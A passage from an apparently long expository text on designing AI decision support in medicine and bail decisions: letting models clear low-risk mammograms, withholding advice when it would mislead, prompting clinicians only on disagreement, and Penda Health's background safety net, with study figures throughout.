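Researchers have come closest to using these rules in breast screening. Most mammograms are normal, and several European programmes have two radiologists read each one. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* simulated the simplest division of cases on 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, that radiologists had already read. An AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. When radiologists read only those scoring above 5, their workload fell by 47%, but 7% of the examinations with true-positive findings went unread. With a cut-off of 2, the workload fell by 17%, and 1% of the examinations with true-positive findings went unread.

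A later Dutch study let the model send women for further tests as well as clear them. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women, carried out in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They chose the cut-offs on half of the women and tested the strategy on the other half. The Radiological Society of North America reported the results in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

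The model produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its own uncertainty. When it was certain, the examination counted as normal if the probability was low, and the woman was to be recalled if it was high. All other examinations went to two radiologists as usual. Verboom explained that the probability alone is often a poor guide to certainty because neural networks tend to be overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* identified the same weakness in Chow's rule.

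The model was certain about 38% of examinations, so the radiologists' workload fell to 61.9% of its usual level. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, against 23.9 with standard double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 against 6.7. Cancer was about as common among the examinations the model was certain about (9.8 per 1,000) as among the rest (8.6), so it was not simply clearing the easy normal cases. In the examinations it was certain about, the model found 85.4% of cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so radiologists would have continued to read more of their mammograms.

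The model alone would have made 19% of the recalls, or about 4.5 for every 1,000 examinations. These women would have gone for further tests without any radiologist seeing their mammograms. According to Verboom, most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammograms, and she suggested that programmes might find the approach more acceptable if radiologists also reviewed the model's recalls. Where the law requires a human decision, this review might be required. It would add little reading because recalls are rare.

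The study was a simulation on stored records, so it assumes that radiologists given only the uncertain 62% would have read them as they did years earlier, when they were reading every mammogram. In an interview with AJMC (2025), Verboom said the numbers probably wouldn't apply to countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

### Dividing mammograms in a working clinic

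The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested such a division on 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that software called Transpara rated each examination for risk. Under the AI strategy, low-risk examinations counted as normal without a radiologist's reading, and two radiologists read the others with the software's support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about seven more women were recalled for each additional cancer found.

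*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, explains that every examination in the trial went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Radiologists therefore still read the low-risk examinations as part of the standard reading. This design was a sensible precaution and gives a fair comparison on the same women, but it does not show how a clinic would fare if it relied on the model alone for two-thirds of its patients.

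Dividing the cases also can't by itself explain the extra cancers. Examinations that the software classified as normal and no radiologist read couldn't add to the detection rate, so all the cancers found under the AI strategy came from the remaining third, which radiologists read with the software's advice in view. The advice may have helped them, or they may have read more carefully because they had fewer and riskier cases. Either way, AITIC tested dividing cases and showing advice together.

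The results also differed by type of scan. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both stayed about the same while workload fell by 65.5%. The tomosynthesis result is the trial's clearest support for dividing cases because workload fell without a rise in recalls.

Two larger studies kept a radiologist on every examination. In the German screening programme, radiologists still read the mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. A later analysis in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* estimated what would happen without those readings. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to an AI-supported arm, in which one radiologist instead of two read low-risk examinations.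 *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the trial reduced reading workload by 44.3%, in an analysis of 80,033 women.

The MASAI trial also followed women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear between a normal result and the next screening. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. So there is no sign that using one reader instead of two for low-risk examinations let more cancers through. But this result gives little evidence about what would happen if no professional read those examinations.

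Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the AITIC researchers also called for automated checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the software's performance before any clinic leaves low-risk mammograms unread. A radiologist who reads every mammogram will notice a blurred image or a run of odd results from the software. Once nobody reads most of them, the clinic needs another way to catch these problems.

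## The case for withholding advice that would not help

A hospital can have a doctor decide every case and still hide the model's advice when seeing it would probably make her decision worse. Results from systems that always show advice give the hospital a reason to try this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the person, the algorithm and the assisted person on the same task. The assisted person outperformed both the unassisted person and the algorithm in only 16 of those articles.

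### The expected-benefit rule

Advice changes a doctor's accuracy only when it corrects a decision she would have got wrong or misleads her on one she would have got right. If all errors are equally harmful, the software should show its advice on a case *x* only when

P(advice corrects her | *x*) > P(advice misleads her | *x*).

This is the same as requiring Giacchetta and colleagues' value of information to be positive, because the cases where advice makes no difference cancel out.

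With two possible answers, the advice can matter only where the doctor and the model disagree. Let *q* be the chance that the model is right in a disagreement, *a*₊ the chance that the doctor accepts its advice when it is right, and *a*₋ the chance that she accepts it when it is wrong. The rule becomes

*q* × *a*₊ > (1 − *q*) × *a*₋.

In the first invented example, the doctor and the model disagreed on 220 cases, and the model was right on 135 of them. If she accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong advice, it corrects 81 of her decisions and misleads her on 51, so the software should show it. But if she accepts 40% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, it corrects 54 decisions and misleads her on 68. The software should then withhold the advice, even though the model is right more often than she is in these cases.

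When the doctor is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice, *a*₊ and *a*₋ cancel and the rule reduces to *q* > ½. A developer can then ignore her reactions and predict only whether she or the model is more likely to be right. Noti and Chen trained their advising policy on a target of this kind.

### Five groups of online participants

Noti and Chen first looked at data from an earlier experiment, in which people estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their own. In 36% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person less accurate. Always showing the algorithm's estimate therefore made people's better first estimates worse in about one in nine predictions.

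Their own experiment had 1,096 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, how likely each defendant was to break the terms of their pretrial release. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew which ones had broken the terms. The algorithm was trained on 47,141 other cases. Participants who received advice entered their own estimate first and could then change it.

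The groups differed in when the algorithm's estimate appeared. The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise, and the error is the distance between the estimate and the outcome. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant who complied gets a linear score of 0.70 and a quadratic score of 0.91.

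| Group (participants) | When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice (258) | Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
| Random (200) | On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always advised (220) | On every case | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| Learned (218) | When the policy predicted that it was closer to the outcome than the participant's | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Omniscient (200) | Only when it really was closer | 0.825 | 0.653 |

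The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic measure and 0.60 on the linear one. The learned policy showed advice on 37.0% of predictions, and the algorithm's estimate was closer than the participant's on 37.5%. The policy's choice to show or hide advice was correct 74.1% of the time. In the group that always saw advice, showing it was correct for only 42.0% of predictions.

The learned group did significantly better than the always-advised group on both scores. On the quadratic score, though, most of the gain over no advice came from having advice at all. Always showing it raised the score by 0.051, and choosing when to show it added another 0.011. On the linear score, the corresponding gains were 0.018 and 0.044.

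The quadratic score is the better guide because people maximize their expected score by giving their honest estimate, whereas the linear score rewards exaggeration. Noti and Chen report that 32.6% of the defendants in their data were high-risk. Someone who answered 0% for every defendant would score about 0.67 on the linear measure, which is better than the omniscient group. Someone who answered 30% every time would score about 0.78 on the quadratic measure, the same as the learned group. So under the best realistic policy, these participants did about as well as someone who knew the average risk and ignored the descriptions.

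That result reflects the task and the participants. The algorithm did only slightly better than a constant guess, and the participants had no experience of bail decisions. Noti and Chen warn that judges and clinicians may behave differently.

### More missed violations

The learned policy also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as a high-risk classification.

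| Group | Compliant defendants classed as high-risk | Violators classed as low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always advised | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Omniscient | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Participants in the learned group missed more than half of the violators. At these rates, among 1,000 defendants of whom 326 are violators, they would raise about 102 fewer false alarms than participants given constant advice but miss about 31 more violators. A court that considers a missed violation more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice.

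The training target probably explains the pattern. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so when a defendant complies, the lower estimate is always closer to it. Most defendants comply, so a policy can do well on this target by showing the algorithm's estimate only when it is lower than the participant's. Participants would then get much more advice to lower their estimates than to raise them.

Suppose the algorithm correctly puts a defendant's risk at 40% and the participant says 20%. In 60 of 100 such cases the defendant complies and the participant's 20% is closer, so the policy would learn to withhold the advice. If the participant would have adopted the 40%, withholding it raises the expected linear score from 0.52 to 0.56 but lowers the expected quadratic score from 0.76 to 0.72. This effect would also account for the learned group's larger gain on the linear score. A developer can avoid the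 problem by training the policy on the harm that the court or hospital wants to reduce.

### Scarce advice and independent judgment

Noti and Chen measured how far people moved towards the advice they saw. Their measure, advice influence, is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (algorithm's estimate − first estimate).

If a participant starts at 60%, sees advice of 30% and settles on 45%, the advice has an influence of 0.5. The average influence was 0.32 in the always-advised group and 0.81 in the learned group.

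Better-chosen advice may not fully explain the influence in the learned group, because influence was 0.77 in the random group, whose advice appeared on cases picked by chance. Within the random group, participants who happened to receive advice less often followed it more closely (the correlation between frequency and influence was −0.29). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect and suggest that people get used to advice that is always there. They add that their design can't rule out other causes for the gap between the groups.

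If people respond more to advice just because it is rare, an advising policy needs to be accurate, because people will also follow any wrong advice it shows them. The random group paid attention to its advice but scored lower than the always-advised group on the quadratic measure.

Withholding advice may also protect skills that the algorithm lacks. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, but participants without advice did so in 10.5% of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The group that always received advice came to avoid zero almost entirely, while the group advised under the learned policy used it in 11.0% of first estimates. That group's first estimates also moved closer to the algorithm's in accuracy during the experiment, and the policy responded by advising less often, which Noti and Chen compare to training wheels. The improvement was much weaker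 when they measured it against what the defendants actually did.

### When a recommendation raises the cost of a mistake

A judge who rejects an algorithm's estimate and turns out to be wrong might face an inquiry, unlike Noti and Chen's participants. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled a decision-maker in the judge's position.

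Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have complied, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing one who goes on to break the terms. A judge who cares only about these outcomes releases a defendant when the probability of a violation is at most

*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant anyway, and he commits a crime. She also bears a personal cost Δ, such as an audit or a hostile headline. Her cut-off after a jail recommendation falls to

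*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ).

With *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 2 and Δ = 2, the risk above which the judge jails a defendant drops from 33% to 20%. She will jail a defendant whose risk she puts at 25% after taking the recommendation into account, although she would release him if she considered only the outcome.

The model also allows for a personal cost when the judge jails someone against a recommendation to release. McLaughlin and Spiess think this cost is usually smaller, since nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They draw a second reason for both costs from research on loss aversion. People may treat the recommended action as the norm and feel a loss more sharply if they caused it by departing from that norm.

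I. J. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this judge because it assumes that evidence changes her beliefs but not the losses from her mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible rule for giving recommendations leads to worse decisions than giving none.

One of their examples shows how silence helps. The judge forms an impression *h* of the defendant in court, and the algorithm produces a signal *m* from his records. Each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the chance that he would break the terms of release is the average of the two. If releasing someone who breaks the terms and detaining someone who would have kept them each carry a loss of 1, the best rule is to release when *m* + *h* ≤ 1. Suppose the judge also expects a personal loss of 2 if she releases someone with *m* above 0.5 who then breaks the terms. She would release such defendants only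 when *m* + *h* ≤ 0.5.

At *m* = 0.55 she therefore jails everybody, although she should release the 45% of defendants for whom *h* is below 0.45. Suppose the software instead hides every signal between 0.45 and 0.55. If she treats a hidden signal as 0.5 and feels no pressure from it, she releases when *h* ≤ 0.5. Her error rate at *m* = 0.55 then falls from 45% to 5%. At *m* = 0.45, where she would decide perfectly if she saw the signal, it rises from zero to 5%. Across the whole band, she still makes far fewer mistakes than when she sees the signals.

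A judge who has no personal reason to fear going against a score would gain nothing from having it withheld, and would lose information. Withholding also helps only if the missing score doesn't itself worry the judge. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a judge may still feel pressure if she can infer from a hidden score that the risk is especially high or low. Their example avoids this by hiding scores in the middle.

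Some evidence from real courts suggests that recommendations do more than change beliefs. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with recommendations changing how much judges risk by making certain decisions. A judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's recommendation has some protection from blame if things go wrong. Judges would not necessarily decide better without the recommendation, since some of the extra leniency may have been right.

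### Advising only where advice can change the decision

In their 2024 paper, McLaughlin and Spiess drop the assumption about why people follow recommendations and assume only that a recommendation never pushes someone in the opposite direction. For example, software that advises a hiring manager can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation. Under their assumption, a recommendation to hire can change her decision only on applicants she would have rejected without it.

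Suppose 100 applicants have similar CVs and 60 of them would do well in the job. After interviews, the manager on her own would hire 55, of whom 50 would do well, and reject 45, of whom 10 would do well. An algorithm that uses only the CVs would recommend hiring all of them, because each is more likely than not to do well. Compared with her own decisions, following that recommendation would add 10 good employees and 35 bad ones. Following a recommendation to reject them all would lose 50 good employees to avoid 5 bad ones. The software should show no recommendation for these applicants, because the manager has learned more from the interviews than the algorithm could from the CVs.

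McLaughlin and Spiess tested recommendations built on different assumptions about how people respond to them. Online participants each made 25 decisions in a hypothetical hiring task. They did better with recommendations designed to add to their own judgment than with ones that simply gave the algorithm's preferred decision. The most successful recommendations came from an algorithm that assumed people would follow it only when they were unsure. Participants who had its help did better than both unaided participants and the best algorithm working alone. Judging by the review of 53 articles, that result is unusual. The experiment compared whole algorithms, so it can't show how much withholding advice contributed.

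Most firms have records of decisions people made without advice, but few have records of how people respond to advice. For these firms, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on people's mistakes as well as on outcomes. If managers tend to follow advice on the cases they handle badly, the algorithm should learn to recognise those cases and concentrate its advice there.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat what the person sees as one more choice for the designer. Their system makes three choices on each case. It decides whether to ask the professional at all, what to show her if it does, and how to combine her answer with the model's. It might show her a confidence score or a warning about reliability, or hide the prediction. With *r* = 1 if the system asks her and 0 if it doesn't, the total loss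 is

(1 − *r*) × (loss from model's answer) + *r* × (loss from combined answer + *c*),

where *c* is the cost of her time. The formula resembles the one for learning to defer, but here her answer depends on what the system showed her.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 and the doctor's time as a loss of 4. On a certain kind of case, the model is wrong 12% of the time. The doctor is wrong 6% of the time if she doesn't see the model's score and 9% if she does. The expected losses are then 12 for the model alone, 10 for the doctor without the score and 13 for the doctor with it, so the system should ask her and hide the score. If a busy day raises the loss for her time to 7, the expected losses become 12, 13 and 16, and the model should answer alone.

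A hospital's costs change often, so Gao and colleagues train one model to predict the result of each possible choice, then use those predictions to find the best choice under current costs without retraining. Their method lets the model decide some cases alone, but a hospital that wants a doctor to decide every case can fix *r* at 1 and choose only what to show. In their tests, the method did as well as the alternatives or better. One test used simulated people based on real interactions and another used recorded responses from radiologists, so no professional worked with the finished system.

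### Hiding advice from clinicians

Medical researchers call this suppression. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee scans for torn ligaments, once with software advice and once without, two weeks apart. Advice raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Over 8,000 readings, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses and misled clinicians on 132 that they had got right on their own. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the mistakes that remained with advice. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the software had misled them.

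The researchers then applied a rule very close to the expected-benefit rule. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the chance that advice would correct a clinician and the chance that it would mislead one. The rule would hide the advice at software scores where it was more likely to mislead. To estimate the effect, they used each clinician's reading without advice for scans with those scores and the reading with advice for the rest. They estimated that this would cut misled diagnoses by 41.7%, or about 55.

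That is at most a 0.7-point gain in accuracy over 8,000 readings, before subtracting the errors on the same scans that clinicians would not have corrected without the advice. Brown and colleagues note that the experiment did not assess the effect on overall performance. The researchers also chose the range of scores using the same readings from which they estimated the benefit, which tends to overstate how well a rule works. Their statistical model also used the share of the forty clinicians who had misdiagnosed the scan without advice, which a hospital wouldn't know for a new patient.

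Brown and colleagues used a second model, an auditor, to predict where the first would be wrong or highly uncertain, and hid the first model's predictions in those cases. They worked with emergency-department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. The model predicted death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours in the triage task, and a return to the emergency department within 30 days in the discharge task.

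The records supplied the clinicians' original decisions, and rules based on earlier research simulated their reactions to the advice, so no clinician took part. Simulated clinicians always accepted the advice for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint. For other patients they accepted it 20% of the time. The simulation let them change a decision only when the model rated the patient as worse off than they had thought, because legal concerns often make doctors reluctant to dismiss a warning.

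The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the realistic version of the model, with the best of the three auditors in the last column.

| Task and hospital | Clinician alone | Model alone | Advice on every case | Best suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
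| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

On triage, the model was better than the clinicians, and hiding some of its predictions lost part of the benefit. On discharge, the clinicians were better, and suppression mostly undid the harm from the advice, though at the Boston hospital switching the model off would have been better still. Brown and colleagues also tested an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, and constant advice from it beat suppression on every task. Across all eight combinations of task, hospital and model, suppression was the best option only once, on discharge at Vanderbilt with the realistic model.

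Withholding advice therefore seems most useful when the clinicians are better than the model overall but the model is right in some cases they get wrong. Part of this pattern comes from the simulation's rules. A simulated clinician who accepts every warning about an elderly patient will accept the false ones too, so hiding false warnings is bound to help, whereas a real clinician might have rejected some of them.

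The knee experiment and Brown and colleagues' simulation both assume, without testing it, that clinicians who see no advice decide as they would unaided. Noti and Chen's design depends less on this assumption, because participants committed to an estimate before they knew whether advice would appear. Brown and colleagues note that the assumption could fail if clinicians started to ignore advice that appears only some of the time, or if they learned that the software hides its doubtful predictions and came to trust the visible ones more. If the patient population then changed and nobody updated the auditor, it would let more wrong predictions through to clinicians who had stopped questioning them. Brown and colleagues propose a three-arm clinical trial in which clinicians get advice on every patient, advice with some predictions hidden, or no advice.

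## The case for prompting only on disagreement

Noti and Chen's advising policy had to predict whose estimate was closer to the truth before deciding whether to show advice. A disagreement prompt doesn't need this prediction, because the software only has to compare the doctor's recorded finding with the model's.

The design is attractive because the model can't influence the doctor's first reading and the software never interrupts her just to confirm an answer she already has.

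### 220 prompts in 1,000 cases

In the first invented example, the doctor and the model agreed on 780 of 1,000 cases and were both right on 765 of them. The software would prompt her on the other 220, where the model was right 135 times and she was right 85 times. If she accepts a share *p* of the correct prompts and a share *q* of the wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is

850 + 135*p* − 85*q*.

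| How she responds to prompts | *p* | *q* | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects them all | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Accepts half, without telling good from bad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 875 |
| Accepts them all | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Accepts most of the correct ones and fewer of the wrong ones | 0.8 | 0.4 | 924 |
| Accepts more of the wrong ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 843 |

Prompts make her worse only if *p* is less than about 63% of *q*, meaning she accepts wrong prompts much more often than correct ones. If she can't tell them apart, her accuracy still falls between her unaided accuracy and the model's. Beating the model is harder, because 135*p* − 85*q* has to exceed 50. If she accepts half of the wrong prompts, she needs to accept about 69% of the correct ones.

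### What silence means

Before the software responds, the doctor has an 85% chance of being right. If no alert appears, that chance rises to 765 out of 780, or 98%. If an alert appears, it falls to 85 out of 220, or 39%.

Because there are only two possible answers and her finding is already on record, she can tell what the model found in every case. No alert means the model's finding matches hers, and an alert means it is the opposite. Showing her the model's finding after hers on all 1,000 cases would give her the same information, so I. J. Good's theorem, the main argument for showing advice every time, gives no reason to prefer doing that.

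The prompt changes only what gets her attention. On the always-on display, the 220 disagreements are scattered among 780 confirmations. Removing the confirmations saves little time, since radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment spent only about six seconds longer on a patient when they saw the model's probabilities. The benefit has to come from her taking the remaining advice more seriously.

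Prompting only on disagreement can give the professional less information than always showing the advice. If the model produces a score, she can't tell from silence whether a score that agrees with her is 0.55 or 0.95. She also can't tell whether the model agrees or the software has crashed.

This design also gives the hospital a record of the doctor's first finding, the model's finding and the doctor's final decision on every case. Once the true diagnoses are known, the hospital can calculate *p* and *q* for its own staff.

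### Raising the bar for an alert

Designers usually don't want an alert for every disagreement, so they add a threshold. Suppose the software prompts the doctor only when the model is confident. This happens in 60 of the 220 disagreements, and the model is right in 50 of those 60.

| | Prompt on every disagreement | Prompt only when the model is confident |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 220 | 60 |
| Prompts that are correct | 135 (61%) | 50 (83%) |
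| Cases with no prompt | 780 | 940 |
| Doctor right when there is no prompt | 765 (98%) | 840 (89%) |
| Correct decisions if she accepts every prompt | 900 | 890 |

She gets far fewer interruptions, and most of them are useful. But she now sees no prompt in 160 disagreements as well as in the 780 agreements, and she can't tell them apart. Of those 160 cases, the model is right in 85 and she is right in 75. If she still takes the lack of a prompt to mean agreement, she will think she is 98% likely to be right when she is actually 89% likely to be.

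A threshold therefore withholds advice, so the theorem applies again. The hospital has to show that the extra attention to 60 good prompts is worth more than the information the threshold hides.

### Why safety nets work in one direction

The safety nets used in breast screening add a second restriction, since they never question a radiologist who suspects cancer.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, supports prompting only on disagreement. It reports how often the reader and the AI were each right when they disagreed about a mammogram. The percentages below come from adding up its counts.

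| Reader | AI right, when only the AI found the mammogram suspicious | AI right, when only the reader did |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 157 of 236 (67%) | 17 of 83 (20%) |
| Senior residents | 215 of 297 (72%) | 23 of 83 (28%) |
| Junior residents | 502 of 683 (73%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

An alert telling a consultant that a mammogram she had judged suspicious was normal would have been wrong four times out of five, and each wrong alert could have led her to dismiss a real cancer. Alerts telling her that a mammogram she had judged normal was suspicious would mostly have been right.

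But the figures in the first column are too favourable to expect in routine screening. The counts imply that at least one in nine of the consultants' readings was of a woman with cancer. Screening programmes find about six cancers per 1,000 women, and when cancer is that rare, most alerts will be false.

Chorev, Shoshan and colleagues (2020), in *The Case of Missed Cancers*, estimated how many alerts a safety net would raise if it prompted radiologists only when the model disagreed with them. They took 2,638 past examinations, including 90 cancers that radiologists had missed, and reweighted the results to match ordinary screening. They set the threshold so that the model would wrongly flag about 1% of healthy women. For radiologists reading mammograms alone, the safety net would raise 10.7 alerts per 1,000 examinations, of which 0.63 would point to a missed cancer and 10.05 would be false.

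So if radiologists accepted every alert, they would make about nine more errors per 1,000 examinations than without the software. Their sensitivity would rise from 77.9% to 80.3%, but their specificity would fall from 96.4% to 95.3%. This would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 16 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The formula with *p* and *q* counts all errors equally, so a screening programme would have to weight its two terms differently.

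The safety net also gave no alert for 79 of the 90 missed cancers. An expert reviewing the images afterward could see 27 of those 79. In a small test with five radiologists and 120 examinations, alerts would have helped three of the radiologists find four more cancers between them, without adding any false alarms.

### A safety net in the German screening programme

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a safety net in routine use. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

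Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer made by the company Vara. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers submitted a report through that viewer. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

The viewer tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. The model's score exceeded the safety-net threshold for about 1.5%, and a radiologist read these without any mark on the images. If she judged one unsuspicious, an alert highlighted the suspicious region, and she had to accept or reject the suggestion. The viewer showed neither a tag nor an alert for the roughly 39% in between. A radiologist who called one of these normal could infer only that the model's score lay between the normal and safety-net thresholds.

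| Stage | Examinations in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Model's score exceeded the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

Leibig and colleagues' simulation of this kind of system assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. In practice, radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and only half of the accepted alerts ended in a recall. This filtering limited false alarms. The alerts led to 337 recalls of women without cancer, or about 1.7 for each cancer found, compared with about 5.9 in the AI group as a whole.

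The PRAIM researchers say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because each woman also had a second reader who might have found some of them. We also can't work out *p* from these figures, because nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts a radiologist rejected had cancer. The researchers plan to find out with two to three years of follow-up.

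### Did the whole programme do better?

After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found in the control group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were similar.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
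| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists could see which examinations were tagged normal before they chose a viewer. Some read those examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer. This put the more suspicious examinations, and more of the cancers, in the control group.

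The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They also gave most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. When they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the effect almost disappeared, as it should. The detection result also held up under several other methods.

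The recall result deserves more caution. The unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group, even though that group had more examinations tagged as normal, which should have lowered the rate. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who recalled more women anyway also used the viewer more. The adjustment is meant to remove this kind of difference, but the claim that detection rose without extra recalls depends on that adjustment, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

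More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have harmed the woman. The adjusted rate of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Of the 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert, 61 (30%) were in situ, compared with 20% of all cancers in the AI group.

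Those 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the adjusted gain. But the viewer also tagged examinations as normal, and the control group had no AI. PRAIM therefore can't show that prompting on disagreement works better than showing the model's assessment on every examination. Vara funded the study, took part in its design and analysis, and employed three of its authors.

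### From a button to a background check

Reading a mammogram means judging whether it is suspicious, but clinicians in a general clinic have to decide what to ask, which tests to order, what the diagnosis is and how to treat it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a safety net for all these decisions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree.

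The first version of AI Consult gave feedback from a large language model when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), this version interrupted the visit and required clinicians to ask for help. An on-request tool also has a more basic weakness as a safety net, because a clinician who doesn't realise she has made a mistake has no reason to press the button.

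Penda's second version, which it introduced in January 2025, checks the record in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns one of three colours:

- Green means that it has no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to read the advice.
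- Red marks a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, though she can leave her decision as it is.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. It first considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited after each entry because they couldn't tell whether the model had found no problems or was still running. The tick showed them that the check had finished and found no problems.

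The thresholds are part of the model's written instructions, which include examples of each colour. When Penda set them too low, the model raised red alerts over missing details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians don't normally record. Penda relaxed the rule for these details but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

### A green tick is weak reassurance

Korom and colleagues had doctors who knew nothing about the study rate a sample of visits, and compared their ratings with the last colour the model gave each visit. For clinicians without access to AI Consult, they used the colours that the software had recorded but not shown to those clinicians.

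| Model's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours do reflect the quality of diagnoses, but diagnoses with a green tick were right about 80% of the time, not 98% as in the invented example. For the choice of tests, error rates were around 30% whatever the colour.

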